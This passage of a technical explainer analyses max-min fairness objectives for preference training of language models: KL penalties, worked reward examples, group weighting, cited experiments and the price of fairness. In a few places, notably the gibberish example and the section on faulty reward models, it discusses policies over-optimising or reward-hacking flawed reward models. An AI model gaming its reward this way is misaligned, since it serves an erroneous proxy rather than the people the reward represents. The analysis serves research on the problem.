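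Any change in the constant changes the max-min policy, but small errors change it only slightly. If the minority's constant is uncertain by 0.1 either way, the policy gives each group between 0.54 and 0.64, which is still far from the average objective's 1 and 0. If it is uncertain by 1, the possible policies range from always giving A to always giving B, and the aim of helping the worst-off group no longer narrows the choice.

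## What the KL penalty does to the worst-off group

The KL penalty limits how much training can help a group if the reference policy rarely gives the answers that group wants, even when the max-min objective puts all its weight on that group. The worst-off group can therefore remain behind the others even after the groups' rewards are put on a common scale.

The KL penalty is the same for every group, so it does not affect which group is worst off under a given policy. The exception is the version by Ramesh and colleagues, where the prompts name the group and each group's answers therefore have their own distance from the reference policy. A group whose answers need a large change can then count as worst off partly because of the penalty.

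### Finding the policy through group weights

Son and colleagues derive the solution for their steering method in three steps, which apply equally to training.

1. **Swap the order.** By the minimax theorem mentioned earlier, the maximum over policies and the minimum over group weights $w$ can trade places:

$$\max_\pi\min_w\Big[\sum_u w_uR_u(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]=\min_w\max_\pi\Big[\sum_u w_uR_u(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big].$$

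2. **Find the best policy for fixed weights.** This is ordinary RLHF with the weighted reward $r_w=\sum_u w_ur_u$, and its solution is

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_w(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_w(x)},\qquad Z_w(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_w(x,y)/\beta}.$$

For a single prompt, the objective equals $\beta\log Z_w-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_w)$. Only the last term depends on the policy, and it vanishes when $\pi=\pi_w$.

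3. **Find the weights.** What remains is $\beta\log Z_w$, so the weights solve

$$w^*=\arg\min_w\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\log\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_w(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This "log-sum-exp" function is convex, so any local minimum is also the global one. It has only as many unknowns as there are groups.

The function's slope with respect to $w_u$ is $R_u(\pi_w)$, the reward that group $u$ gets from the policy. Moving weight from a better-off group to a worse-off one therefore lowers the function. The process stops when the groups' rewards are equal or when the better-off group has no weight left. Which of these happens depends on $\beta$ and the reference policy.

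*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the same formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. A large $\beta$ weakens the evidence, so the prior dominates.

### A reference policy that favours the majority

Suppose the reference policy in the running example gives A 70% of the time, B 10% and C 20%. The majority then starts with an expected reward of 0.82 and the minority with 0.22.

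Let $w$ be the minority's weight. Both groups value C equally, so their rewards are equal only if the policy gives A and B equally often. The ratio of these two probabilities under $\pi_w$ is

$$\frac{\pi_w(A)}{\pi_w(B)}=7\,e^{(1-2w)/\beta},$$

which equals 1 when $w=(1+\beta\ln 7)/2$. A weight cannot exceed 1, so training can equalise the rewards only if $\beta\le 1/\ln 7$, or about 0.51.

At $\beta=0.3$, the log-sum-exp function falls from 0.52 with equal weights to a minimum of 0.44 when the minority's weight is 0.79, then rises to 0.48 when the minority has all the weight. At the minimum, both groups get 0.53. At $\beta=1$, the function keeps falling as weight moves to the minority, from 0.52 with equal weights to 0.29 when the minority has all the weight. The max-min policy is then the same as the policy from training for the minority alone, but the minority still gets only 0.37, while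 the majority gets 0.69.

| Policy | Probability of A, B, C | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Population average | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Average objective, β = 1 | 0.76, 0.06, 0.18 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| Max-min, β = 1 | 0.52, 0.20, 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Average objective, β = 0.3 | 0.86, 0.02, 0.13 | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
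| Max-min, β = 0.3 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

A stronger KL penalty shrinks the difference between the objectives. At $\beta=0.3$, choosing max-min over the average raises the minority's reward by 0.44 and lowers the population average by 0.23. At $\beta=1$, the gain is 0.20 and the loss is 0.11.

Average training leaves the minority worse off than the reference policy did, and a strong KL penalty limits that harm. Max-min training improves the minority's outcome, but the same penalty limits the improvement. A developer who switches from the average to max-min without changing $\beta$ therefore keeps a penalty that once protected the minority but now reduces its gains.

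Comparing the objectives at the same $\beta$ is also not quite fair, because max-min training then moves the policy much further from the reference. The reference policy already leans towards the majority, so the average objective requires little change. Halpern and colleagues discuss a benchmark for Nash learning that compares policies allowed to move equally far from the reference. In the example, average training at $\beta=0.3$ and max-min training at $\beta=1$ move about the same distance, 0.09 and 0.08, and give rewards of (0.93, 0.09) and (0.69, 0.37) respectively.

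The threshold of 0.51 depends on how rare the minority's favourite answer is. If the reference policy still gave A 70% of the time but gave B only 0.1% of the time, equal rewards would require $\beta$ to be below about 0.15. The threshold also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as halving $\beta$. A value of $\beta$ that works with one set of reward models may therefore be far too high with another.

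*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) proposes a shortcut for max-min training, based on the claim that the solution always puts all the weight on one group. The developer could then identify that group in advance and train for it alone. The claim is true at $\beta=1$ in the example but not at $\beta=0.3$. There the shortcut would select the minority and produce rewards of (0.32, 0.74), making the majority the worst-off group with 0.32 instead of 0.53. The least favourable weights fall on a single group when the policy is fixed, but changing the weights also changes the policy.

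### Does a strong penalty spread the weights?

Son and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion about the penalty. Their objective multiplies the rewards by $\lambda=1/\beta$, so a low $\lambda$ means a strong penalty. They state that a low $\lambda$ spreads the weights across objectives and a high $\lambda$ concentrates them on one. The exact weights in the example show the reverse, since the minority's weight is 1 under a strong penalty and approaches 0.5 as the penalty vanishes.

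The appendix cited for this claim does not prove it. It shows only that every objective with positive weight ends up with the same expected value, which is compatible with either pattern. In the exact solution, a very strong penalty keeps the policy almost identical to the reference, so the group that starts lowest stays lowest and takes all the weight, unless the groups start nearly tied. A weak penalty can also put all the weight on one group, but only if that group is still lowest when the policy is optimized for it alone.

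Their claim does describe the algorithm they ran, which stops before reaching the exact solution. For each block of text, the algorithm starts with equal weights and makes a limited number of updates. Each update multiplies an objective's weight by the exponential of a negative number, and the size of that number grows with $\lambda$. The weights therefore stay nearly equal when $\lambda$ is low and shift heavily towards the worst-performing objective when it is high.

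One update in the running example shows how large the difference can be. With a step size of 1 and the weights rescaled to sum to one, the minority's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.51 when $\lambda=0.1$ and to almost 1 when $\lambda=10$. Its exact weight is 1 when $\lambda=0.1$ and 0.60 when $\lambda=10$.

The algorithm draws several candidate blocks from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest weighted value. How far it moves from the reference policy depends mainly on the number of candidates and the length of each block. $\lambda$ does not control this distance, because it multiplies every candidate's value equally and so cannot change which one is kept once the weights are set. Here it acts more like a dial between equal weighting and worst-case weighting than like a penalty. When Son and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10, low values gave results similar to equal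 weighting, and high values concentrated on the weaker objective, harmlessness.

### What the steering experiments found

Son and colleagues tested the algorithm on Gemma-2-2b-it, an open model with two billion parameters. They trained value functions to predict the final reward of an unfinished answer and used them to score the candidate blocks. The main baseline used the same procedure with equal weights.

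Results on a dataset of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness show how the benefit of max-min changes as the method is allowed to move further from the reference policy. Using more candidates and shorter blocks allows it to move further. The divergence figures are upper bounds for the max-min method, and those for equal weighting are nearly identical.

| Tokens per block | Candidates | Upper bound on KL | Worst-case reward, equal weights | Worst-case reward, max-min |
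|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 256 | 16 | 3.0 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 2 | 2.9 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 4 | 9.4 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 8 | 18.1 | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 16 | 27.7 | 1.12 | 1.27 |

The max-min method does better in every row. With short blocks, its advantage grows from 0.08 with two candidates to 0.17 with eight, then falls to 0.15 with sixteen. This roughly fits the worked example, where max-min also differs more from the alternative when the policy can move further.

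Moving far from the reference model does not by itself help the weakest objective. A model that Son and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning on equally weighted rewards had an estimated divergence of 336, but its worst-case reward was only 0.78. They also trained an ordinary model to imitate 16,000 of the max-min method's answers, and it reached a worst-case reward of 1.00 with a divergence of 8.5. The imitating model needs to generate only one answer per prompt and takes 0.32 seconds per 100 tokens, compared with 3.28 seconds for the full method.

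On UltraFeedback, a dataset of general requests, the method balanced five objectives. Equal weighting made safety worse while improving the other four, whereas max-min raised the worst-case reward more than the baselines did at four of five block lengths. In a third test, the model wrote one-sentence comments on everyday situations, which were scored on up to ten values, such as autonomy and compassion. Max-min beat equal weighting throughout, but both methods did worse as the number of values grew, because raising the score on one value was more likely to lower the score on another.

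These experiments give better evidence about the algorithm than about fairness between people. Each objective is a single quality of an answer, such as harmlessness, and no real group of people wants only that. The value functions also learned from the same reward models that scored the results, so a gain may partly reflect those models' mistakes. That would fit GPT-4o's grades, which showed no reliable advantage over equal weighting.

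### Protection against a faulty reward model

The KL penalty is meant to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward models, so lowering $\beta$ to help the minority weakens that protection. The risk may be greater under max-min, because a small group supplies few comparisons. Its reward model is therefore likely to be among the least accurate, and max-min often gives that model the most influence.

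An error in the minority's reward model can hurt the group. Suppose the example has a fourth response, gibberish that the reference policy gives one time in a thousand. It is worth nothing to either group, but the minority's reward model wrongly scores it at 3.

At $\beta=1$ the max-min policy gives the gibberish 1.5% of the time, and the minority's true reward is almost unchanged at 0.36. At $\beta=0.3$ the policy gives the gibberish 10% of the time, and the minority's true reward falls from 0.53 to 0.32. The majority's true reward rises from 0.53 to 0.63, because the faulty score makes the minority look satisfied and the objective shifts weight to the majority. The weaker penalty is better for the minority if the reward model is accurate and worse if it contains this error.

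Son and colleagues report a possible case of such over-optimisation. In a separate test, they drew complete answers from the original model and used the reward models directly to choose the one with the highest worst-case reward. GPT-4o compared the chosen answers with the original model's. The win rate was 53.5% with two candidates, 54.2% with eight and 52.6% with sixteen. When they chose by the equally weighted reward instead, the win rate rose from 54.2% with two candidates to 57.0% with sixteen.

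They attribute the decline to errors in the harmlessness reward model, since choosing by harmlessness alone also did worse with more candidates. The decline from 54.2% to 52.6% could be chance, because with 1,024 prompts it is about one standard error of a single win rate. The 4.4-point gap between the two ways of choosing at sixteen candidates is more suggestive of a real effect. But the block-by-block max-min method reached 59.1% while moving further from the original model, so taking the minimum does not always lead to this problem.

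The penalty is also a crude protection. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies training on automatic checks of answers, points out that such a penalty limits the size of a change but not its direction. It penalizes the policy for giving answers that the reference policy rarely gave, whether they are gibberish or the answers a neglected group wants. In the example, B and the gibberish are both rare, and only the reward model distinguishes them.

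*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments on reward hacking. Staying close to the original model's mix of accepted answers helps only if that mix is better than the one training would produce. In one setting where training was improving the mix, raising $\beta$ to 0.3 reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

### The reference policy's own bias

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that the reference policy can bias the trained policy even if the reward model is perfect. Suppose 60% of people prefer tea to coffee, but the reference policy suggests coffee 80% of the time. At $\beta=1$, training multiplies the reference policy's 4 to 1 odds of suggesting coffee by the 2 to 3 odds that a person prefers it. This gives odds of 8 to 3, so the trained model still suggests coffee 73% of the time.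 Replacing KL with another divergence from the same family does not remove the bias.

One proposal replaces the KL penalty with a reward for varied answers, chosen so that the model gives each answer as often as the reward model's preferences imply. In tests on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, this reduced the mismatch with those preferences by 29% and 41%. Unlike max-min, the method aims to reproduce the balance of preferences and gives the worst-off group no priority. Measuring the mismatch this way also assumes that the reward model is correct.

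The same change of reference policy matters under max-min. If the reference policy gave A, B and C a third of the time each, max-min training at $\beta=1$ would give both groups 0.54, compared with (0.69, 0.37) under the original reference policy. But for a real language model, a reference policy that treated all possible texts as equally likely would mostly produce nonsense. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply their method only to responses that resemble natural language.

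*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* emphasises the opposite danger, that without a penalty, a policy that maximises a single reward gives only the highest-scoring response and ignores minority preferences. The average objective in the example does this when $\beta=0$, always giving A. Max-min without a penalty also gives a single response, C, but both groups get 0.6, so collapse onto one response hurts the minority only when the minority dislikes that response.

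Developers can also reset the reference policy during training by replacing it with the current policy and then continuing. In theory, $k$ rounds of training at $\beta$ with the same reward give the same result as one round at $\beta/k$. In the example, two rounds of max-min training at $\beta=1$ bring both groups to 0.53, exactly as one round at $\beta=0.5$ would. In practice, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resets gave a significantly higher true reward than a lower $\beta$ in ordinary RLHF, though both reached similar scores on the learned reward model. It is not yet known whether this carries over to max-min training, where the weights can change after each reset.

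Another approach is to change the examples used to train the reference policy. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) traced how models' positions on topics such as immigration and abortion changed during training. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Most of the change happened in the first stage, when the models learned from example answers. Models trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, became more neutral, while those trained on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, became more supportive.

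Later preference training changed these positions little, even with a method that has no reference policy, so the KL penalty cannot be the only cause. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets usually expressed similar values, which provided little signal for changing the model's positions. They built 9,453 pairs of answers with opposing positions. Training on these with PPO, which includes the penalty, still moved a Llama model's support for immigration by no more than 0.02 in either direction. DPO raised it by 0.53 when the preferred answers supported immigration. With PPO, a smaller $\beta$ allowed larger changes, which supports their view that the penalty limited how far the model's positions moved.

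A developer can therefore help a neglected group before preference training by including more of the answers that group wants in the early examples. In the running example, suppose these extra examples changed the reference policy to 60% A, 20% B and 20% C. Max-min training with the same penalty ($\beta=1$) would then give the groups (0.54, 0.51) instead of (0.69, 0.37). But the developer would have to know which groups to include before any preference data could show that one was missing.

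## How much average performance is given up

The effect of the max-min objective on average performance depends on how the average weights the groups. In the running example without a KL penalty, switching to max-min replaces response A, worth 1 to the majority and 0 to the minority, with C, worth 0.6 to both. The average falls from 0.8 to 0.6 if the groups are weighted by their 80% and 20% shares of the population, but rises from 0.5 to 0.6 if they are weighted equally.

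Weighting groups equally makes sense for comparing countries or languages, where the small ones should still affect the result, but it understates what a large majority gives up. Chakraborty and colleagues report the plain mean of two groups' win rates even where one group is ten times the size of the other. Srewa and colleagues average each group's score over the test questions, then take the plain mean over groups.

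### When the best average and the best minimum coincide

Every policy produces a pair of expected rewards, one for the majority and one for the minority. The attainable pairs form a region, and its outer edge is the frontier, where one group can gain only if the other loses. In the example, the frontier runs in straight lines from A at (1, 0) to C at (0.6, 0.6) to B at (0, 1). Max-min selects the point on the frontier where the rewards are equal, if there is one. The average objective selects a corner, and the groups' shares determine which one.

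The two objectives agree when both groups like the same responses, which was nearly true of the short, positive film reviews in the MaxMin-RLHF experiment. They also agree when there is a good enough compromise. If C were worth 0.85 to both groups, it would have a higher average than A even with an 80% majority. Max-min gives up the most average performance when there is no compromise. If A and B were the only responses, max-min would give each of them half the time, for an average of 0.5 instead of 0.8.

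For two groups, a short argument limits the cost. The max-min policy also has the highest weighted average for some fixed weight $w$ on the majority. At that weight the average objective's policy does no better, so its advantage at the true share $\eta$ can come only from the difference between $\eta$ and $w$:

$$\text{cost}\;\le\;(\eta-w)\,(G_{\text{avg}}-G_{\text{mm}}).$$

Here $G$ is the majority's reward minus the minority's under each policy. In the example, $w$ can be as high as 0.6, $G_{\text{avg}}$ is 1 and $G_{\text{mm}}$ is 0, so the limit is $0.2\times 1=0.2$, which equals the actual loss in average reward. If average training left a gap of only 0.1 between the groups and $w$ were 0.5, max-min could lower average reward by at most 0.03. Max-min therefore gives up a lot of average reward only where average training leaves a large gap between the groups.

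### The highest possible price

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, worked out how bad the loss can get. They define the price of fairness as the share of the highest possible total utility that a fair rule gives up. With $n$ parties, the price of max-min is at most

$$1-\frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}.$$

The bound assumes that utilities are never negative, that every party counts equally in the total, and that every party has the same highest attainable utility. It also assumes that the set of attainable utilities is closed, bounded and convex, where convex means that any mixture of two attainable outcomes is attainable.

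The two-group case shows where the formula comes from. Set each group's highest attainable reward to 1.

1. Let $\varphi$ be the highest reward that both groups can have at once. Giving each group its favourite half the time provides at least 0.5 to both, so $\varphi$ is at least 0.5.
2. Suppose one group gets 1. The other can then get at most $2-1/\varphi$. If it could get more, mixing that outcome with the second group's favourite would give both groups more than $\varphi$, which is impossible.
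3. The highest total is therefore at most $3-1/\varphi$, while max-min secures at least $2\varphi$.
4. The ratio of these totals is $2\varphi^2/(3\varphi-1)$. It is lowest at $\varphi=2/3$, where it equals 8/9, so max-min gives up at most 1/9, or 11%.

In the worst case, one response is worth 1 to the first group and 0.5 to the second, while another is worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second. A max-min policy gives the first response two-thirds of the time, so each group gets 0.67 on average and the total is 1.33. Always giving the first response would bring the total to 1.5.

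The limit rises quickly with the number of groups. Bertsimas and colleagues also give a bound for proportional fairness, the rule that maximises Nash welfare.

| Number of groups | Max-min gives up at most | Nash welfare gives up at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 9% |
| 3 | 25% | 18% |
| 5 | 44% | 31% |
| 10 | 67% | 47% |
| 100 | 96% | 81% |

Losses can reach the max-min limits in ordinary problems. Suppose three people send data over a network with two links, each with a capacity of 1. One person needs the first link, another needs the second, and the third needs both. Serving only the first two gives a total of 2. Max-min gives everybody half a link's capacity, for a total of 1.5, a loss of 25%. Helping the third person lowers the total because any capacity they receive is taken from both of the others. Max-min training lowers a language model's average performance in the same way when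 one group's favourite answers displease every other group.

Population weights change these limits. The 11% bound for two groups counts them equally, so max-min can give up more when their sizes differ. In the running example it gives up 0.2 out of 0.8, or 25%. With an 80 to 20 split the limit is 37.5%, which the example would reach without C. As the majority approaches the whole population, the limit approaches 50%. It cannot go higher with two groups, because alternating between their favourites always gives each group at least half of its maximum.

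A language model can usually satisfy the convexity assumption by choosing among different answers at random. A public notice has only one text, so the assumption fails and max-min can give up almost all of the highest possible total. For example, if the possible texts are worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.01, 0.01) to two groups, max-min selects the last, which has a total of 0.02 instead of 1, a loss of 98%.

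The assumption of equal maximums is harder to justify. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025), a manuscript submitted to a journal, accepts it where utilities only represent each party's preferences, because rescaling them then changes nothing, but rejects it where they measure a quantity such as years of healthy life after a transplant. It proves tighter limits on the loss from fairness when maximums are unequal, and finds that the loss is greatest when one party can gain a great deal and the others very little.

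In the Pell Grant chatbot example, the two groups have different maximums, since mentioning the grant is worth up to 5 to the poorer students and omitting it is worth up to 1 to the wealthier ones. When maximums differ, Bertsimas and colleagues measure each party's utility as a fraction of its own maximum before applying max-min. The chatbot then mentions the grant half the time, for a total of 3 out of a possible 5. This is a loss of 40%, and their bound for this case is 47%. MaxMin-RLHF does not rescale rewards in this way, so the chatbot would mention the grant one time in six and the loss would be 67%, well above the bound. If the wealthier students count for 80% of the average, the losses shrink to 10% with rescaling and 17% without it.

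A percentage loss in average reward is also meaningful only if the reward scale has a meaningful zero, and rewards learned from pairwise choices don't have one. In the running example, adding 1 to every reward would reduce the loss from 25% to 11% without making anyone better or worse off. For learned rewards, it is safer to report the absolute loss of 0.2, although that still depends on the units.

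### The MaxMin-RLHF win rates, weighted by population

The experiments of Chakraborty and colleagues seem to show that max-min gives up no average performance. The table below gives their average win rates at each ratio, weighted by the groups' shares. Each cell gives the result for MaxMin-RLHF, then for training on a single reward model.

| Pair of groups | 1:1 | 2:1 | 6:1 | 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
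| Simple, expert | 58.8, 54.0 | 58.3, 53.2 | 57.9, 53.8 | 57.7, 54.2 |
| Concise, informative | 55.3, 53.9 | 55.0, 54.3 | 54.7, 51.7 | 54.6, 53.2 |
| Friendly, unfriendly | 56.7, 54.2 | 57.0, 53.3 | 57.5, 56.4 | 57.6, 55.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF has a higher population average than single-reward training in all twelve cells, by 0.7 to 5.1 points. But no policy can have a higher average than the one that maximises it, so the true loss in average performance from max-min fairness is never negative. Single-reward training was probably a poor way to maximise the average, as the theory of pooled choices predicts. To measure the loss, researchers would need to train another model on the population-weighted average of the same two reward models.

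The test was also too small to detect a modest loss in average performance. With 50 prompts, the standard error of a difference in win rates is about 10 percentage points. Detecting a 2-point loss would take a standard error of about 1 point, which requires about 5,000 prompts. Win rates also measure how often an answer is better, not by how much, so a majority could get noticeably worse answers while its win rate against the original model stayed the same.

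### Changing only the group weights

Ramesh and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because their method and its baseline learn from the same choices and differ mainly in how much each group counts. They call the method group robust preference optimization (GRPO), which is unrelated to the better-known reinforcement learning algorithm with the same initials. It treats training as a game in which the policy is trained to lower the weighted loss while mirror descent shifts the weights towards the groups with the highest losses.

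1. Draw a group $g$ with probability $N_g/N$, its share of the data, and then one comparison from that group.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_\alpha \ell N/N_g)$, where $\ell$ is the policy's loss on the comparison and $\eta_\alpha$ is a step size. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to one.
3. Adjust the policy to reduce the loss on that comparison, multiplying the size of the change by the group's weight and by $N/N_g$.

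The factor $N/N_g$ corrects for unequal amounts of data. A group with 20% of the comparisons is sampled one time in five, but each of its comparisons counts five times as much. A group's weight therefore grows because the model predicts its choices badly, not because the group supplied more comparisons.

Ramesh and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. Training only the last layer of a language model gives a convex loss. The bound also depends on the smallest group's share of the data. With two groups, if the smaller one supplies 1% of the comparisons instead of half, reaching the same guarantee takes fifty times as many steps.

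The first tests of the method used artificial data with two groups, eight possible responses and 300 comparisons. Both groups shared the policy's four adjustable parameters, and no single setting suited both. The baselines were ordinary training and training that weights each comparison by the inverse of its group's size. Each test was run 20 times. The two measures were the worst group's prediction loss and its reward error, which is the reward the group loses because the policy chooses the wrong response.

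When the groups differed only in size, at 20% and 80% of the data, the method did only slightly better than weighting the groups equally, and in one version the results were identical. A developer whose groups differ only in size can therefore use equal weighting instead. The method helped more when one group's preferences were harder to learn, which equal weighting cannot correct, and it helped most clearly when the groups differed in both size and difficulty.

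The gains were not universal. The method has two versions, one based on DPO and one on identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces DPO's loss with a squared error to reduce overfitting. When both groups shared the same features and one was harder to learn, the IPO version gave the worst group a lower prediction loss but a higher reward error than ordinary IPO did. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Max-min training on losses can therefore hurt the group it is meant to protect, even while lowering that group's loss.

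The Gemma-2B test mentioned earlier used 2,554 survey questions, with 572 for Nigeria, 570 for Egypt, 376 for India, 309 for China and 712 for Japan. Each prompt named the country, and the model learned to prefer that country's most popular answer to another answer chosen at random. Over five runs, the IPO version of the method gave a lower worst-country loss and higher worst-country accuracy than ordinary IPO, and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served countries.

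The method raised the weights of the second and fifth groups, for which the model was least accurate before preference training. If the groups are numbered in the order above, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan has the most data, so a shortage of comparisons cannot explain the model's low accuracy for that group.

Ramesh and colleagues give no average across countries for either method, so the experiment shows a benefit to the worst-served country but not how much performance the others lost. The comparison also favours each method on the measure it optimises, because they adjusted the learning rate according to the worst group's loss for their method and the average loss for ordinary IPO. With a tenth of the data set aside for testing, China's accuracy depends on about 31 questions, each worth about 3 points.

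The method has no significant advantage when groups are balanced and equally hard, which is consistent with the limit derived above on how much average performance is lost. If average training already treats the groups alike, max-min training can only slightly improve results for the least-satisfied group, and it lowers the average only slightly.

Poorly learned rewards can lower average performance further. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that MaxMin-RLHF performs significantly worse when groups supply unequal amounts of data, and they improve its results in almost all their experiments by learning the rewards better, without changing the objective. A developer who finds that max-min training has lowered the average should check the smaller groups' reward models before concluding that the objective is at fault.

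## Which groups count, and can small ones be measured?

The max-min objective protects only the groups for which a developer has fitted a reward model. Someone must therefore decide how to divide the population before training starts, and every group must supply enough comparisons for an accurate reward model.

### Dividing people by country, age or gender

The simplest way to divide people into groups is by labels they already have, such as the countries and demographic groups that Srewa and colleagues use. These groups are easy to name and check, but people who share a label often disagree.

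Suppose the developer in the running example doesn't know about the 80 to 20 split and divides the population into men and women, each with the same mix. Each group then averages 0.8 from A, 0.2 from B and 0.6 from C. Max-min selects A, as the average objective does, and a fifth of each group gets nothing.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. Some responses leaned towards traditional or secular values, or towards economic security or self-expression. The average preference was near the middle, but every country had substantial numbers of people in all four combinations of these values.

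The demographic labels that matter also vary with the subject. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) trained a model to predict how people of different backgrounds judge whether a text is toxic, offensive or polite. Different characteristics mattered in different datasets, and in some, individual taste may explain more of the disagreement than any demographic label.

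People also belong to several groups at once. Suppose a population is split equally among young people in cities, old people in cities, young people in the countryside and old people in the countryside. One policy gives 0 to the young in cities and the old in the countryside, and 1 to everyone else. The young, the old, city dwellers and country dwellers all average 0.5, so this policy scores higher under max-min over those four groups than one that gives everybody 0.45, even though half the population gets nothing.

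Treating every combination of characteristics as a separate group solves this problem but leaves little data for each group. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations. Zhang and colleagues released a dataset of 233,319 comparisons, which would provide only about 228 per combination even if people were spread evenly across them.

### Finding groups from people's choices

Clustering groups people whose choices are alike, so it doesn't need group labels. MaxMin-RLHF puts each annotator entirely in one cluster. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) instead gives each annotator a probability of belonging to each cluster. If two clusters are equally common, and an annotator's choices have a probability of 0.336 under the first and 0.06 under the second, the annotator's data counts 85% towards the first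 and 15% towards the second.

They also prove that clustering can fail however many people take part. Suppose, for example, that half of a population likes humour and the other half dislikes it equally strongly. If each person makes one comparison, every pair of responses splits the population 50 to 50, as it would if nobody cared about humour. They propose asking each person to choose among three responses instead. Suppose the responses have humour scores of 1, 0 and −1, and each person's reward is the score if they like humour and its negative if they dislike it. The divided population chooses the middle response about 24% of the time, while an indifferent population chooses it a third of the time.

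The proof covers people who make one comparison each. Several comparisons per person also reveal the split in this example. If someone compares a funny answer with a serious one twice, and the reward gap is 1, their two choices match 61% of the time in the divided population and 50% in the indifferent one. A developer who clusters people therefore needs to know which choices came from the same person, or to collect choices among three or more responses.

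Clustering also cannot find a preference if people never see responses that differ on it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one, but if the model writes only secular replies, the data don't show this disagreement. Across the models they tested, a set of four responses sampled in the usual way included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. When they asked a model for four responses that represent diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

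The developer must also choose the number of clusters. Gopinadh and colleagues tried two to six clusters for their 60 simulated raters and chose three by silhouette score, which measures, from −1 to 1, how much closer each item is to its own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. Three clusters scored only 0.199. There were in fact three groups, but the clusters matched them poorly, scoring 0.443 where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. This may be because the groups differed largely in how long they wanted answers to be, and length was only one of the 385 numbers describing each rater.

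Separate reward models for the three clusters still narrowed the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose from 56% to 64% for the group that the pooled model had served best, but that group became the worst served. The experiment used 60 simulated raters, so it is weak evidence about clustering real people.

Even accurate clusters group people by preference, not by disadvantage. Low-income students who want different things from a chatbot would end up in different clusters, so the developer might never notice that the model served these students as a group badly.

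### A 1% group that is hard to please

Adding a cluster can change the result for everyone. Suppose a third group makes up 1% of the population, and the first two groups still split the other 99% 80 to 20. The third group gets 0.1 from each of A, B and C. Another response, E, gives all three groups 0.2.

| Response | Majority (79.2%) | Minority (19.8%) | Third group (1%) | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
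| A | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.595 | 0.1 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

Without a KL penalty, max-min selects E. Compared with C, E lowers the reward of 99% of people from 0.6 to 0.2 and raises that of the other 1% from 0.1 to 0.2. For every hundred people, the losses total 39.6 and the gains total 0.1. Max-min still selects E alone when responses can be mixed, because the third group's reward rises only as E becomes more common, and that group's reward remains the lowest until E is the only response.

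If the developer had asked for two clusters, the third group would have joined one of the larger ones and the policy would have given C almost every time. The number of clusters, which researchers usually treat as a technical setting, determines whether nearly everyone keeps or loses two-thirds of their reward. Adding a group can never raise the best achievable minimum, so dividing people more finely makes it more likely that a small group with low rewards will determine the policy.

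A defender of max-min can reply that the third group is the worst off and that the rule exists to protect such groups. This is persuasive if the 1% speak a language that the model handles badly and E is a plainer style of writing that they can follow. It is much less persuasive if they simply dislike chatbots, although the rewards are the same in both cases.

The developer could ignore groups below some size, but a 2% threshold would leave both kinds of group unprotected. Minimising the largest regret selects C, because the third group could get at most 0.2 and so loses only 0.1. Maximising Nash welfare never uses E here either. If the model can recognise the third group's members, it can give E to them alone, without making anyone else worse off.

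### Hostile, expensive and missing preferences

Ronald Dworkin raised a similar problem for theories that aim at equal welfare. Someone who has cultivated a taste for plovers' eggs and champagne needs more money than other people to be equally satisfied, and it seems unfair to make other people pay for that taste. Rawls held that people are responsible for adjusting their aims to what they can fairly expect. Max-min training has no such principle, and it gives more influence to groups that are harder to satisfy.

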